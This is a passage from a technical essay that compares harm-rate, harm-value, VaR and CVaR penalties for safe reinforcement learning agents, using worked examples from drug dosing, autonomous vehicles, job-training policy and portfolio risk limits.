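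These are large relative reductions in a very small harm. With the paper's parameters, the expected harm at 19.3 mg works out at about 0.005 points on the symptom scale, compared with an average improvement of about 10.4 points. At that dose, about 0.4% of patients do worse than they would have without the drug, by 1.2 points on average. At 17.3 mg, about 0.1% do worse, by roughly 1 point. The lower dose therefore reduces expected harm mostly by making harm rarer rather than milder. Because the expected harm is so small, β has to be as high as 100 to lower the dose by 2 mg. Richens and colleagues defend such a high weight by arguing that medical treatments need a high ratio of benefit to harm.

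The model may understate the harm. Its variation in drug response comes from the random effects in a meta-analysis, which usually describe differences between trials, not between patients. The model also includes a noise term, but this is the same for a patient with and without the drug, so it cancels out of the harm calculation. If patients' responses vary more than they do in the model, more patients will do worse on the drug than without it.

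### A formula for normally distributed outcomes

The supplement to Li and colleagues' paper adapts their method to the harm value. Suppose that, among patients in a given state, the outcomes under the action and the baseline are jointly normal. Let Δ be the action's average advantage over the baseline, and let s be the standard deviation of the difference between the two potential outcomes, so that

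s² = σₐ² + σ_b² − 2ρσₐσ_b.

Here σₐ and σ_b are the standard deviations of the outcomes under the action and the baseline, and ρ is the assumed correlation between them. Then

harm rate = Φ(−Δ/s),

harm value = s × φ(Δ/s) − Δ × Φ(−Δ/s),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and φ(z) is the height of the normal curve at z.

For example, if an action is 1 point better on average (Δ = 1) and s is 2, the harm rate is 31% and the harm value is 0.40, so harm averages about 1.3 points when it occurs. If both Δ and s double, the harm rate stays at 31% but the harm value doubles to 0.79, which affects how cautious each penalty makes the agent.

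The calculations for Alice and for the drug use the special case ρ = 1, in which the same luck applies under both actions. This assumption can greatly affect the expected harm. The trade that adds $10 to Alice's return has no expected harm when ρ = 1, but the formula would give it an expected harm of about $52 if ρ were 0, because her luck after the trade would then be unrelated to her luck without it.

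A designer can train an agent on the harm value by replacing the harm rate with the harm value and leaving the rest of the algorithm unchanged. Li and colleagues don't report an experiment comparing agents trained on the two penalties, so their results don't show which works better.

One of their simulations provides indirect evidence, because it trains the agent with the harm-rate penalty but measures the average size of harm. When β rose from 0.1 to 0.5, average harm fell from 0.070 to 0.043. Raising β to 0.9 left average harm at 0.043 but reduced the discounted outcome from 1.712 to 0.981. The agent may have been giving up much of the outcome to avoid losses too small to affect the average. This evidence is weak, because another table in the supplement has different results for what seems to be the same setting with β = 0.5.

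### Charging a vehicle only for the damage it adds

Constrained reinforcement learning usually penalises an agent for every violation of a safety limit and raises the penalty until the violations stop. This method fails when some violations are unavoidable. If a truck starts a few metres from a wall at high speed, no policy can prevent the crash, so the penalty keeps rising and makes learning unstable.

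Vaskov, Schwarting and Baker (2024), in *Do No Harm*, avoid this by adapting Richens and colleagues' definition of harm. They charge the agent only for violation beyond what a default safe policy, such as braking hard, would have incurred. Let V be the worst violation that follows from a given state under the agent's policy, and V₀ the worst under the default policy. Positive values are violations and negative values are safety margins. Leaving out discounting, the charge is

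max(0, V − max(0, V₀)).

Suppose the agent has a crash of severity 8. If braking would have led to a crash of severity 5, the penalty is 3. If braking would have avoided the crash, the penalty is the full 8. If the agent's crash had severity 4 and braking would have led to one of severity 5, the penalty would be zero, because braking would have been worse. Because of the inner maximum, the agent also gets no penalty for leaving a smaller safety margin than the default, as long as it stays safe.

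To calculate the penalty, the algorithm returns to each state the agent visited and simulates the next few steps under the default policy. It keeps random factors, such as the grip of the road, the same as they were for the agent. A learned function then estimates what would happen after those steps. Unlike medical records, a simulator can therefore supply the missing potential outcome.

The constraint requires the expected harm to be zero. Harm is never negative, so its average is zero only if it is practically always zero. In principle, limiting the size of harm therefore has the same effect as limiting its probability. Vaskov and colleagues make this point and test both versions. In practice the agents don't reach zero, and the choice of measure affects what they learn.

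In the first task, a rover drives along a U-shaped corridor with uncertain road friction. Its default policy is to brake as hard as possible while steering towards the middle. In the second task, a truck parks a trailer whose wheelbase varies and is hidden from the agent. Violations in this task count for more at higher speeds, to reflect the energy of the collision. The truck's default policy is to brake as hard as possible without turning the wheel. Half of the rovers and 22% of the trucks start in situations where the default policy would fail.

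Vaskov and colleagues compared ten ways of training the agent. Two came from earlier papers: direct behaviour specification, which counts violations, and instantaneous constrained learning, which limits the violation at each moment. The other eight used four kinds of limit, each with one version for size and one for probability. The first, an ordinary limit, applies to all violations, and its agents train only from starting points chosen to be safe. The second is the default policy's average violation. The third compares the agent's expected violation with the default's at each state, and the fourth uses the harm charge above. The table shows the results of tests from 20,000 random starting points. Success is the share of vehicles that reach the goal safely, counting only those that start where the default policy would be safe. Harm is the share that do worse than the default.

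| Training method | Rover, success | Rover, harm | Truck, success | Truck, harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct behaviour specification | 95% | 6% | 90% | 18% |
| Instantaneous constrained learning | 93% | 9% | 89% | 20% |
| Ordinary limit, size | 92% | 10% | 90% | 18% |
| Ordinary limit, probability | 96% | 5% | 91% | 16% |
| Default's average, size | 96% | 6% | 79% | 23% |
| Default's average, probability | 97% | 4% | 92% | 19% |
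| Expected difference, size | 97% | 5% | 90% | 14% |
| Expected difference, probability | 89% | 3% | 92% | 18% |
| Harm, size | 96% | 5% | 93% | 11% |
| Harm, probability | 99% | 2% | 93% | 17% |

A harm-based limit gave the best results in both tasks. Limiting the probability of harm worked best for the rover, while limiting the size of harm worked best for the truck, where it even led to a lower probability of harm (11%) than limiting that probability directly (17%).

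Vaskov and colleagues explain that the truck can often avoid harm only by braking at exactly the maximum rate, which their training algorithm rarely tries because it samples actions at random around an average. Under a limit on probability, braking almost hard enough is penalised as much as not braking at all. Under a limit on size, each improvement reduces the penalty, which presumably guides the agent better towards zero harm. The rover, by contrast, can avoid harm by steering towards the middle of the corridor, which is easier to find by chance.

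The tables don't show how much the results vary between training runs, and many of the differences between methods are only a few percentage points. Vaskov and colleagues used the same training settings for all ten methods, tuned for the group, so some methods might do better with their own settings. The extra simulation added fairly little training time, 5% for the rover and 25% for the truck, but it would add more with a slower simulator.

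Little later work seems to build on this method. Li and colleagues cite it among risk-sensitive and constrained approaches but do not compare their own agent with it.

### Whether the sizes can be trusted

Unlike the harm rate, the harm value depends on the scale used to measure the outcome, and changing the scale can reverse which of two losses counts as larger. Suppose drug A lowers one patient's count of CD4 immune cells to 700, when standard treatment would have kept it at 1,000. Drug B lowers another patient's count to 50 instead of 200. On the raw count, A does twice as much harm as B (300 cells against 150). On a logarithmic scale, B does almost four times as much harm as A. Doctors may have good reasons to prefer one scale, but they can't choose between them from the data alone.

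A defender can reply that the average outcome also depends on the scale, so anyone who trusts the scale there has little reason to reject it in the penalty. Changing only the units also doesn't require a new β, because it multiplies the average outcome and the harm value by the same number.

This reply seems right but incomplete. A scale can be adequate for ordinary outcomes but poor at the extremes, which include the most severe losses, and the penalty weights errors in measuring those losses 1 + β times as heavily as errors in measuring gains.

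The problem is harder when an action affects several things at once. A cancer treatment may extend a patient's life while causing pain and expense, and calculating the harm value requires a single number that combines these effects. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their framework handles only one outcome and leave conflicting outcomes to future work. Calculating the harm rate requires only a ranking, but someone still has to decide whether a longer, more painful life is better or worse overall.

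### One large loss against many small ones

Another objection is that, under the harm value, sparing many people a small loss can outweigh a large loss to one person. Suppose one policy leaves each of 100 people 1 point worse off than under the baseline, while another leaves one person 60 points worse off and everyone else unaffected. The total loss is 100 points under the first policy and 60 under the second, so an agent that penalises the harm value chooses the second. Many people would find that unfair to the person who loses 60 points.

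A harm-rate penalty, which counts the people harmed, favours the second policy even more strongly, because the first policy harms all 100 people and the second harms one. The objection is therefore to adding up harm across people, and it gives no reason to prefer the harm rate.

The harm value offers some protection when the savings are gains above the baseline. Each person's shortfall is at least zero, so one person's gain never reduces the harm recorded for another. A limit based on averages lacks this protection, so when Vaskov and colleagues required only that the average violation be no worse than the default policy's, an agent could offset extra damage in some situations by doing better in others. For the truck, the size version of this limit had the worst results in the table, with harm in 23% of cases.

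Gains still count in the average outcome, so they can outweigh a loss if they total more than 1 + β times its size. With β = 9, a loss of 50 points counts as 500, so the agent accepts it if more than 500 other people each gain a point. A higher β raises that number but never rules out the exchange. Someone who thinks that no number of small gains can justify a severe loss needs a separate limit on severe losses.

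A designer who only wants to give large losses more weight can penalise the average of the squared shortfall. In the example above, the first policy has a total of 100 and the second has 3,600, so the agent chooses the first, which spreads the loss. Vaskov and colleagues note that such transformations leave a limit of zero harm unchanged, but can change which policy is best under a penalty or a limit above zero. Squaring also makes the agent more dependent on the scale, since an error that doubles a measured loss quadruples its penalty.

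## Which penalty keeps the agent closer to the baseline

Either penalty makes the agent stay with the baseline more often, because the baseline itself is never penalised. Which penalty keeps the agent closer to the baseline depends on how large the losses are and on what the penalty weight β means in each case.

### What β measures

When β multiplies the harm rate, it is measured in outcome units per harmed case, but when it multiplies the harm value, it has no units. Converting incomes from dollars to cents therefore means raising a harm-rate β from 1 to 100 to keep the agent's behaviour the same, while a harm-value β can stay as it is.

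Since the harm value equals the harm rate times the mean harm when harmed, the charge for the harm value is larger when

β for the harm value × mean harm when harmed > β for the harm rate.

With both weights at 1, the harm-value penalty makes the agent more cautious than the harm-rate penalty does when harmed people lose more than one unit on average, and less cautious when they lose less. This holds for any distribution of outcomes.

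### Three courses, one penalty weight

Suppose a government is deciding whether to replace its job-training course. Each possible replacement changes a participant's monthly income, compared with the existing course, by a normally distributed amount with mean Δ and standard deviation s. The table uses the formulas from the previous section, with β = 1 for both penalties and income in dollars. The existing course scores zero, so the agent switches only if a replacement scores above zero.

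| | Δ | s | Harm rate | Harm value | Δ minus harm rate | Δ minus harm value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Course A | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.31 | 0.002 | −0.30 | 0.003 |
| Course B | 50 | 100 | 0.31 | 19.8 | 49.7 | 30.2 |
| Course C | 10 | 100 | 0.46 | 35.1 | 9.5 | −25.1 |

The harm-rate penalty rejects course A, which changes incomes by about a cent, but accepts course C, which leaves 46% of participants worse off by an average of $76. The harm-value penalty accepts A and rejects C. Both penalties accept course B.

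Courses A and B could be the same course. If an analyst recorded course B's effects in tens of thousands of dollars, Δ would be 0.005 and s would be 0.01, as for course A. The harm-rate penalty would then reject course B, which it accepts when the effects are in dollars, because β = 1 would mean a penalty of $10,000 per harmed participant.

### The gain each penalty requires

The harm-value penalty gives courses A and B the same verdict because its verdict depends only on the ratio z = Δ/s. The harm value is s × [φ(z) − zΦ(−z)], and the agent accepts an action if Δ is more than β times this. Dividing both sides by s gives

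z > β × [φ(z) − zΦ(−z)].

The left side rises with z and the right side falls, so they cross once. When β = 1, they cross at about z = 0.28. Courses A and B have a ratio of 0.5 and pass, while course C has a ratio of 0.1 and fails.

The harm rate of a normally distributed gain, Φ(−z), also depends only on this ratio. For a single decision, the harm-value penalty therefore acts as a ceiling on the harm rate:

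| β on the harm value | Smallest acceptable Δ/s | Highest acceptable harm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.28 | 39% |
| 10 | 0.94 | 17% |
| 100 | 1.72 | 4% |

The exact ceilings depend on the normal distribution. With a lopsided distribution, the same harm rate could come with much larger or smaller losses.

The harm-rate penalty requires a minimum average gain, which levels off as the spread grows, but it sets no such ceiling. The next table shows the smallest average gain allowed under each penalty when β = 1.

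| s | Harm-rate penalty | Harm-value penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.020 | 0.0028 |
| 1 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 27.6 |

The two requirements are equal when s is about 1.4. Below that, the harm-rate penalty keeps the agent closer to the baseline, and above it the harm-value penalty does. Because the gain here is normally distributed, a positive average gain means a harm rate below 1/2, so an average gain of more than β/2 always satisfies the harm-rate penalty, however widely individual results vary. For other distributions the harm rate can approach 1, so the average gain may have to reach β.

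### The jump at the baseline

The baseline's own harm rate is zero, but an almost identical action can have a harm rate of 1/2, as with the two brands of blood pressure pill. With β = 5, the agent loses 2.5 points for choosing such an action, even if nobody loses more than a thousandth of a point. If the action is very slightly better on average, the harm rate is still almost 1/2. The harm value, however, shrinks to zero as the differences in outcome do. If those differences are normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation s, the harm value is about 0.4 × s.

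The jump in the harm-rate penalty discourages small changes more than large ones. Suppose each extra milligram of a drug raises a patient's outcome by 1 point on average, with a standard deviation of 2, and both the average and the spread grow in proportion to the increase. Any increase then has a harm rate of 31%. With β = 1, the harm-rate penalty is 0.31 points, which outweighs the average benefit of an increase below 0.31 mg but not that of a 10 mg increase. The harm-value penalty is 0.40 points per milligram, less than the average benefit, so even the smallest increase is worthwhile. Doctors often prefer to begin with small adjustments, which the harm-rate penalty discourages most.

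The jump occurs even when the dose changes only slightly, but a designer can still introduce the change gradually by giving the new dose to a few patients at first. If 1% of patients get it, the overall harm rate is 0.31%, and the average gain is 1% of what it would be if everyone got it.

If the assumed correlation ρ is below 1, the normal formula that Li and colleagues use gives a harm rate of 1/2 when the action and the baseline are the same, because it treats them as two separate draws. The code therefore has to set the baseline's harm to zero explicitly.

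Economists have studied a similar jump in models of individual choice. *Aspiration level, probability of success and failure, and expected utility* (2008) shows that adding the probabilities of reaching and missing a target to expected utility is equivalent to using a utility function that jumps at the target. The harm-rate objective has this form if the outcome is the gain over the baseline and the target is zero. But in *No aspiration to win?*, Diecidue, Levy and Ven (2015) found no support for a jump at zero in two lottery experiments. This is some evidence that people don't treat crossing from a tiny gain to a tiny loss as serious in itself, though lottery choices may be a poor guide to the ethics of harming patients.

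### Counting only harm above a margin

One remedy is to count a case as harmed only if its shortfall exceeds a margin, as Kallus's definition allows. A margin of five cents cuts course A's harm rate to almost zero, so the agent accepts it. Adding a margin does little about the opposite problem: even a margin of $5 lowers course C's harm rate only from 46% to 44%, and the agent still accepts the course under the harm-rate penalty.

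A margin also moves the jump in the penalty without removing it. With a margin of 5 points, a loss of 4.9 incurs no penalty and a loss of 5.1 incurs the full β. Suppose an action takes 4.9 points from 90% of patients and gives 50 points to the other 10%. The average rises by 0.59 and the harm rate above the margin is zero, so the agent accepts the action at any β, even though it leaves 90% of patients worse off.

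*Beyond Conditional Average Effects* (2026) describes another version from earlier work, which divides outcomes into good and bad at a threshold. This version has a different flaw, which is that it ignores changes that don't cross the threshold. If the threshold for high blood pressure is 140, a rise from 139 to 141 counts as harm, but a rise from 141 to 190 does not. Kallus's definition avoids this by applying the margin to the difference between outcomes. It also allows weights that vary with a person's characteristics, so the same loss can count as harm for a frail patient but not for a healthy one.

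Someone has to choose the margin. Medical researchers have a related concept, the minimal clinically important difference. *A Practical Guide to Interpret a Randomized Controlled Trial* (2026) defines it as the smallest effect that patients and clinicians would consider meaningful, and says researchers must set it in advance. *Probability of worthwhile effect of monotone-response treatments* (2026) considers the probability that a treatment's effect exceeds a threshold k, and says k must also be set in advance. Researchers who choose k after seeing the data can pick a value that suits their conclusion.

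Regulators offer little more than principles for choosing a margin. For trials meant to show that a new drug is not unacceptably worse than an existing one, the European Medicines Agency requires both clinical and statistical reasons for the margin and says that no rule covers every clinical situation. A designer can't simply borrow these margins, because they apply to average differences between groups, and a loss that is acceptable on average may not be acceptable for an individual.

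The choice of margin can change which option looks better. *Worst-Case Win Ratios Under Partially Specified Outcome Hierarchies* (2026) simulates a treatment that reduces deaths and hospital stays. It also slightly improves quality of life for 50% of patients, worsens it for 35% and greatly improves it for 15%. The paper compares random pairs of treated and untreated patients, and ignores quality-of-life differences below a margin. The treatment comes out ahead at margins of 0.25, 0.75 and 1.25 but slightly behind at about 0.65, because a larger margin removes wins and losses at different rates. The harm rate counts only losses, so for any one action it cannot rise as the margin increases, but the ranking of two actions can still change. An action that harms 30% of patients by 3 points each is worse than one that harms 10% by 8 points each if there is no margin, but better if the margin is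 5.

### Between counting and measuring

A designer can also remove the jump by choosing a measure between the harm rate and the harm value. *Managerial Risk Preferences for Below-Target Returns* (Laughhunn, Payne and Crum, 1980) uses a model by the decision theorist Peter Fishburn that raises each shortfall below a target to a power and averages the results. A power of 0 gives the probability of a shortfall, a power of 1 gives the expected shortfall, and a power of 2 gives the average squared shortfall.

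Raising the shortfall to any power above 0 removes the jump. For an action with the same average as the baseline and s = 0.01, the harm rate is 0.5, the harm value is 0.004, and the average square root of the shortfall (a power of 0.5) is 0.04. The square root still penalises a small loss out of proportion to its size, but the penalty shrinks to zero as the loss does. The drawback is that β has units such as the square root of a dollar, which are hard to explain to anyone who has to approve the policy.

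Laughhunn and colleagues estimated the power for 224 business managers from hypothetical choices, such as a certain loss of $10 against an even chance of losing $20 or nothing. In this model, preferring the gamble implies a power below 1, which is closer to counting losses than the harm value is. When no loss was ruinous, 71% of the managers were in that range. When the researchers introduced a ruinous loss for 75 of the managers, 64% switched to risk-averse choices, which imply a power above 1. No single power seems to describe the managers' attitudes to both ordinary and ruinous losses. The managers were also judging losses to themselves or their companies, whereas an agent's harm falls on other people.

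### Rescaling the penalty

The simplest response to the three courses is to choose a better β. A price of $1 per harmed participant is far too high for a course that costs people a cent and far too low for one that costs them $76. The same difficulty arises with ordinary safety costs. *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization* (2026) recommends choosing β according to the scales of the reward and the cost. In a test where an agent had to avoid holes, β had to be larger to achieve similar results when the cost of each hole was lower.

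Finding a suitable penalty value can take a lot of tuning. *Viability of Future Actions* (2025) reports that the smallest penalty that keeps an agent safe depends on the reward function, the discount factor and how strongly the algorithm encourages random behaviour. A very high penalty can make learning numerically unstable. *CSPO* (2026) reports that the large penalties often needed to enforce a limit can also make an agent overly conservative.

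*Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) introduces a method that can automate part of the adjustment by making tuning independent of the relative numerical scales of reward and cost. For the harm rate, a designer could also multiply β by the spread s in each state. The outcome would then depend only on Δ/s, as it does under the harm-value penalty. With β = 1, the agent would accept harm rates of up to 36%, close to the 39% that the harm-value penalty allows.

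But this undermines the main argument for counting people. The charge would be one cent for each participant harmed by course A and $100 for each one harmed by course C. The charge for harming a person would be higher in a state where results vary widely, even if that person lost no more than someone in another state. A designer who accepts such differences has little reason to prefer the harm rate to the harm value.

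### Capping the harm rate

A cap doesn't require a penalty weight. A limit of 35% in each state would allow courses A and B and forbid course C, whatever currency is used. For normal gains, it would give the same results as a harm-value penalty with a suitable β.

Many proposals cap the average harm rate across the population. *Quantifying Individual Risk for Binary Outcomes* (2024), for example, maximises the average benefit while keeping the policy's overall harm rate below a threshold. The agent can then harm many people in one group if it harms few in others. If the designer applies the cap to the highest harm rate consistent with the data, the agent becomes even more cautious.

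The jump remains when the harm rate is capped. Suppose the limit is 5% and a hospital wants to switch patients to the other brand of blood pressure pill because it is cheaper. The switch has a harm rate of 50%, so the hospital could make it for only 10% of patients. That would use up the whole allowance and leave none for a treatment with large benefits. A cap therefore needs a margin as well.

Caps also make the penalty jump during training. Algorithms commonly enforce a cap by adjusting β as the agent learns. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that, for a fixed policy, the β that solves this adjustment problem exactly is zero as long as the average cost is within the limit. The agent then has no incentive to reduce harm that the cap permits, and the penalty switches on abruptly once the cost exceeds the limit. Stooke and colleagues observe that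 the usual gradual adjustments make costs oscillate and overshoot the limit. They address this by also adjusting β according to how fast the cost is changing, while *Structural Dual Adaptation* adds a term that makes β respond smoothly.

### When a larger penalty no longer reduces harm

In Li and colleagues' linear simulation, which produced the previous section's harm figures for different β, the agent appears to become far too cautious under the harm-rate penalty. Each simulated patient has a state X. The average outcome is 0.3 + 0.4X under the baseline and 0.3 − 0.2X under treatment, so the immediate effect of treatment is beneficial when X is negative and harmful when X is positive. Treatment also raises the next value of X by 0.3. The table shows the results as β increases.

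| Policy | Discounted outcome | Average harm |
|---|---|---|
| Agent ignoring harm | 2.304 | 0.126 |
| β = 0.1 | 2.264 | 0.070 |
| β = 0.3 | 2.060 | 0.047 |
| β = 0.5 | 1.712 | 0.043 |
| β = 0.7 | 1.402 | 0.043 |
| β = 0.9 | 0.981 | 0.043 |
| Random treatment | 1.548 | 0.134 |

The smallest penalty reduces average harm by 44% and lowers the outcome by less than 2%. At β = 0.7 and 0.9, the agent does worse than one that treats patients at random, although average harm is no lower than at 0.5. In the non-linear simulation, by contrast, raising β from 0.6 to 0.9 cuts average harm from 0.067 to 0.035 and lowers the outcome from 3.741 to 3.380, still well above the 2.799 from random treatment.

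The constant 0.043 is hard to interpret. It measures the size of harm, so the harm rate may have kept falling after β = 0.5. The printed formula for average harm also includes the harm treatment would cause in every state patients reach, whether or not the agent treats them. If the code follows that formula, even an agent that never treats anyone has a positive score, and 0.043 may be close to the lowest score possible.

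The mismatch between the supplement's tables, noted in the previous section, may come from a mislabelled β. Two chart captions give β = 0.5 for the linear simulation, but the results by sample size that seem to correspond to those charts match the figures for β = 0.1 in the table above. The value matters because the paper describes the outcome as only slightly below that of the agent that ignores harm, which is true at β = 0.1, but at β = 0.5 the outcome is 26% lower.

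The penalty's jump at the baseline might seem to explain the collapse. The simulation appears to use the same random noise for both actions (ρ = 1), so the noise cancels out of the comparison and treatment changes the outcome by exactly −0.6X. In a given state, treatment therefore harms either everyone or no one. When X is just above zero, the loss is tiny but the agent still receives the full penalty β.

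However, the agent can avoid that penalty with little loss in outcome. A rule of treating only when X is negative never harms anyone, and its average outcome is at least 0.3 at every step. Random treatment has an average outcome of 0.3 plus a tenth of the average X, and it pulls the average X towards −0.25. Random treatment therefore does worse than this rule if patients start with an average X of zero or below. An agent that correctly maximised the penalised objective would do at least as well as the rule at every β, so it should also beat random treatment.

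The low outcomes at β = 0.7 and 0.9 therefore probably come from estimation or training errors. One possible source is the harm-rate formula, which divides by s. The true s is zero when the noise is shared, so near X = 0 a small error in the estimated treatment effect can change the estimated harm rate from 0 to 1.

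## Rare but severe harm

Neither the harm rate nor the harm value singles out the tail, the small share of cases with the largest losses. Financial economists have developed measures that do, and researchers in safe reinforcement learning have begun to use them.

### Two actions with the same average

Suppose action A has a 30% chance of leaving a person 1 point worse off than the baseline, and otherwise leaves them 2 points better off. Action B has a 1% chance of leaving a person 100 points worse off, and otherwise leaves them 2.12 points better off. On average, both actions leave the person about 1.1 points better off.

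The harm rate is 0.3 for A and 0.01 for B, so an agent that penalises the harm rate chooses B. The harm value is 0.3 for A and 1 for B, so an agent that penalises the harm value chooses A.

Because the harm rate ignores the size of a harm, raising the penalty weight β is a poor fix. An agent that penalises the harm rate prefers B to the baseline until β reaches about 110. At that weight, it would also reject an action that takes one point from 2% of people and gives everyone else 2 points. An agent that penalises the harm value rejects B once β is above 1.1 and still accepts A until β reaches about 3.7.

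The harm value also has a weakness, which is that it doesn't reflect how harm is distributed. Suppose action C takes 1 point from everyone, while action D takes 100 points from 1% of people and leaves the rest unaffected. Both lower the average by 1 point and have a harm value of 1, so they get the same score at every β. A harm-rate penalty favours D because it harms fewer people.

A tie between the two actions is reasonable if losing 100 points is 100 times as bad as losing 1. But a company that could easily absorb a certain loss of $1 million might go bankrupt if it lost $100 million, so it would have good reason to avoid even a 1% chance of that. Squaring the shortfall would give the two actions different penalties, but in squared units, whereas the measures that financial firms use keep the original units.

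### Value at risk and CVaR

Value at risk (VaR) is the smallest number z that the shortfall L exceeds in at most a fraction q of cases, so that P(L ≤ z) ≥ 1 − q. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average shortfall in the worst fraction q of cases. The table gives both for the four actions.

| Action | Harm rate | Harm value | VaR, worst 5% | CVaR, worst 5% | CVaR, worst 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
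| A: 30% lose 1 | 0.30 | 0.3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B and D: 1% lose 100 | 0.01 | 1 | 0 | 20 | 100 |
| C: everyone loses 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The VaR of B and D is zero because fewer than 5% of people lose anything. It would still be zero if those people lost a million points each, so VaR, like the harm rate, can fail to reflect the size of a rare loss. CVaR averages the losses of the worst 5%, made up of the 1% who lose 100 and another 4% who lose nothing, so it is 20. CVaR therefore ranks D as much worse than C.

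CVaR seems to require finding the worst cases first and then averaging them. A formula by the mathematicians Rockafellar and Uryasev, which Hou, Chen and Rui (2026), in *BCPPO*, also use, avoids this:

CVaR = the minimum over η of { η + E[max(0, L − η)] / q }.

The expectation in the formula is the harm value with a margin of η, since it counts only the part of each loss above η. For action A with q = 5%, setting η to 0 gives 0.3/0.05 = 6, and setting it to 1 gives 1 + 0 = 1. No other η gives less than 1, so the CVaR is 1. For B, η = 0 gives 1/0.05 = 20 and η = 10 gives 10 + 0.9/0.05 = 28. The minimum is at η = 0, so the CVaR is 20. A learning agent can adjust η along with its policy, because lowering the expression in braces improves both.

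Some papers define CVaR more simply, as the average of all losses at or above the VaR. By Hou and colleagues' definition, this is correct for continuous distributions. It can be badly wrong for others, such as B, where every loss is at or above the VaR of zero, so the simpler definition gives 1 instead of 20.

CVaR is closely related to the harm value. When q is 100%, the two are equal. More generally, if an action harms no more than a fraction q of people, all the harm falls within the worst q, and

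CVaR = harm value / q.

CVaR then ranks such actions as the harm value does. At q = 5%, for example, losing 100 points with a probability of 1% and losing 1,000 points with a probability of 0.1% both have a CVaR of 20. To tell them apart, the designer has to choose a q below 1%, but a smaller q leaves fewer cases from which to estimate the average. Whatever q is, CVaR leaves out everything outside the worst q of outcomes. If an action takes 100 points from 1% of people, its CVaR at 1% is 100 whether the other 99% lose nothing or lose 99 points each.

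Applying CVaR to the shortfall can give a different result from applying it to the outcome itself. Suppose 20% of patients die under standard care, and a new treatment saves half of them without harming anybody. The worst 5% of outcomes are deaths under either treatment, so the CVaR of the outcome shows no improvement. The CVaR of the shortfall is zero, because the new treatment leaves no patient worse off. Most research on tail risk in reinforcement learning measures total cost, which implicitly assumes that a zero-cost baseline is available in every situation.

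### When harm is already certain

Penalising the harm rate gives the agent no reason to limit damage it can no longer avoid. Suppose an agent has given a patient the wrong drug, and the patient will now do worse than under standard care whatever happens next. Giving an antidote would limit the loss to 10 points, while doing nothing would lead to a loss of 40. The harm rate is 1 in both cases, so the agent receives the same penalty, β.

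The agent may still choose the antidote, because its objective also includes the patient's outcome. But each point of damage counts only once, whereas under a harm-value penalty it would count 1 + β times. In many robot tasks the agent lacks even this incentive to limit damage, because the reward measures only progress towards a goal and a separate signal records collisions. If a delivery robot receives a single fixed penalty for any trip with a collision, a second or more violent collision on the same trip adds nothing to the penalty.

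A harm-rate penalty can even encourage the agent to risk more damage. Suppose that instead of the antidote, the agent could order an operation after which half of patients recover fully and half lose 60 points. The operation has an average loss of 30 points, three times that of the antidote. Its harm rate is only 0.5, however, so the agent's scores are

- antidote: −10 − β
- operation: −30 − 0.5β.

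The agent orders the operation once β is above 40, so raising β to make the agent more cautious can lead it to choose more recklessly. Under a harm-value penalty, the antidote scores −10(1 + β) and the operation scores −30(1 + β), so the agent prefers the antidote at any β.

The problem depends partly on the baseline. The examples above compare the patient with one who had standard care from the start. Li and colleagues instead compare each action with the baseline action in the patient's current state. If standard care after the wrong drug is the antidote, then giving the antidote has a harm rate of zero and operating has a positive one. This removes the incentive to gamble in this example, but the penalty still doesn't favour the mildest of the actions that are certain to do worse than the antidote.

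### Investors who limit the chance of a loss

Basak and Shapiro (2001), in *Value-at-Risk-Based Risk Management*, found a similar problem in finance. In their model, an investor maximises the expected utility of wealth at a future date while keeping the probability of ending up below some floor, such as 90% of initial wealth, to at most α. This is a limit on VaR. The investor can trade continuously and buy protection against any particular state of the market.

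The best strategy divides the possible states of the market into three groups. In good states, the investor behaves like someone with no limit. In moderately bad states, the investor buys just enough protection to end up exactly at the floor. In the worst states, which have a total probability of α, the investor buys no protection, because protecting against those states costs the most and the limit allows the investor to go without it. The investor's risk aversion doesn't affect which states these are.

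An investor with a VaR limit also pays for protection in the moderately bad states by giving up wealth in the other states, including the worst ones, and so loses more in the worst states than an investor without a limit. The investor also gambles in a way that resembles the medical example. When the market has fallen close to the point where protection stops, the investor puts a larger share of wealth into stocks than an unrestricted investor would, hoping to get back to the floor.

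Basak and Shapiro's remedy is to limit the expected loss below the floor. Their measure is the harm value with the floor as the baseline, except that it weights each loss by the price of protection in that state, so losses in bad markets count for more. They say that an unweighted limit would lead to a similar strategy. Under the expected-loss limit, the investor buys partial protection against the worst states and ends up with more wealth there than an unrestricted investor. The investor never puts a larger share of wealth in stocks than the unrestricted investor, and is no more likely to end up below the floor.

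Basak and Shapiro calculated losses in the worst states under both limits for 81 combinations of risk aversion, time horizon and strictness. Losses under the VaR limit were 1.01 to 16 times those under the expected-loss limit. The ratio was 1.9 for an investor with logarithmic utility, a three-month horizon, a 5% chance of falling below the floor and an expected-loss limit of 1% of initial wealth.

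These ratios exaggerate the damage that a VaR limit does. In the same calculations, losses under the VaR limit were only 1% to 10% larger than those of an investor with no limit. Most of the gap between the two limits exists because the expected-loss limit reduces losses, and a stricter expected-loss limit reduces them more. The calculations are therefore good evidence that a limit on probability fails to control severe losses, but weaker evidence that it makes them much worse.

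The result also depends on Basak and Shapiro's assumption that prices change smoothly. *Value-at-risk-based risk management in a jump-diffusion model* adds sudden jumps and finds that they push the investor towards protecting wealth in every state, which eases the problem. If severe accidents are the hardest to prevent, a learning agent may face a similar choice, although it doesn't buy protection in a market. Under a limit on the probability of accidents, it would then do best to allow severe ones up to that limit.

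### Limiting CVaR instead of a probability

A limit on VaR is a chance constraint, because it limits the probability that a loss exceeds a threshold d. Limiting CVaR to d is stricter. If more than a fraction q of people lost more than d, then everyone in the worst q would lose more than d, so their average loss, which is the CVaR, would also exceed d. Keeping CVaR at or below d therefore guarantees that at most a fraction q of people lose more than d.

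The reverse doesn't hold. Action B satisfies the rule "at most 5% of people may lose more than 10 points", because only 1% do. But its CVaR at 5% is 20, so it breaks a CVaR limit of 10. To satisfy that limit, an action that makes some people lose 100 points could affect at most 0.5% of them, and one that makes them lose 1,000 points could affect at most 0.05%. The chance constraint would allow 5% in both cases.

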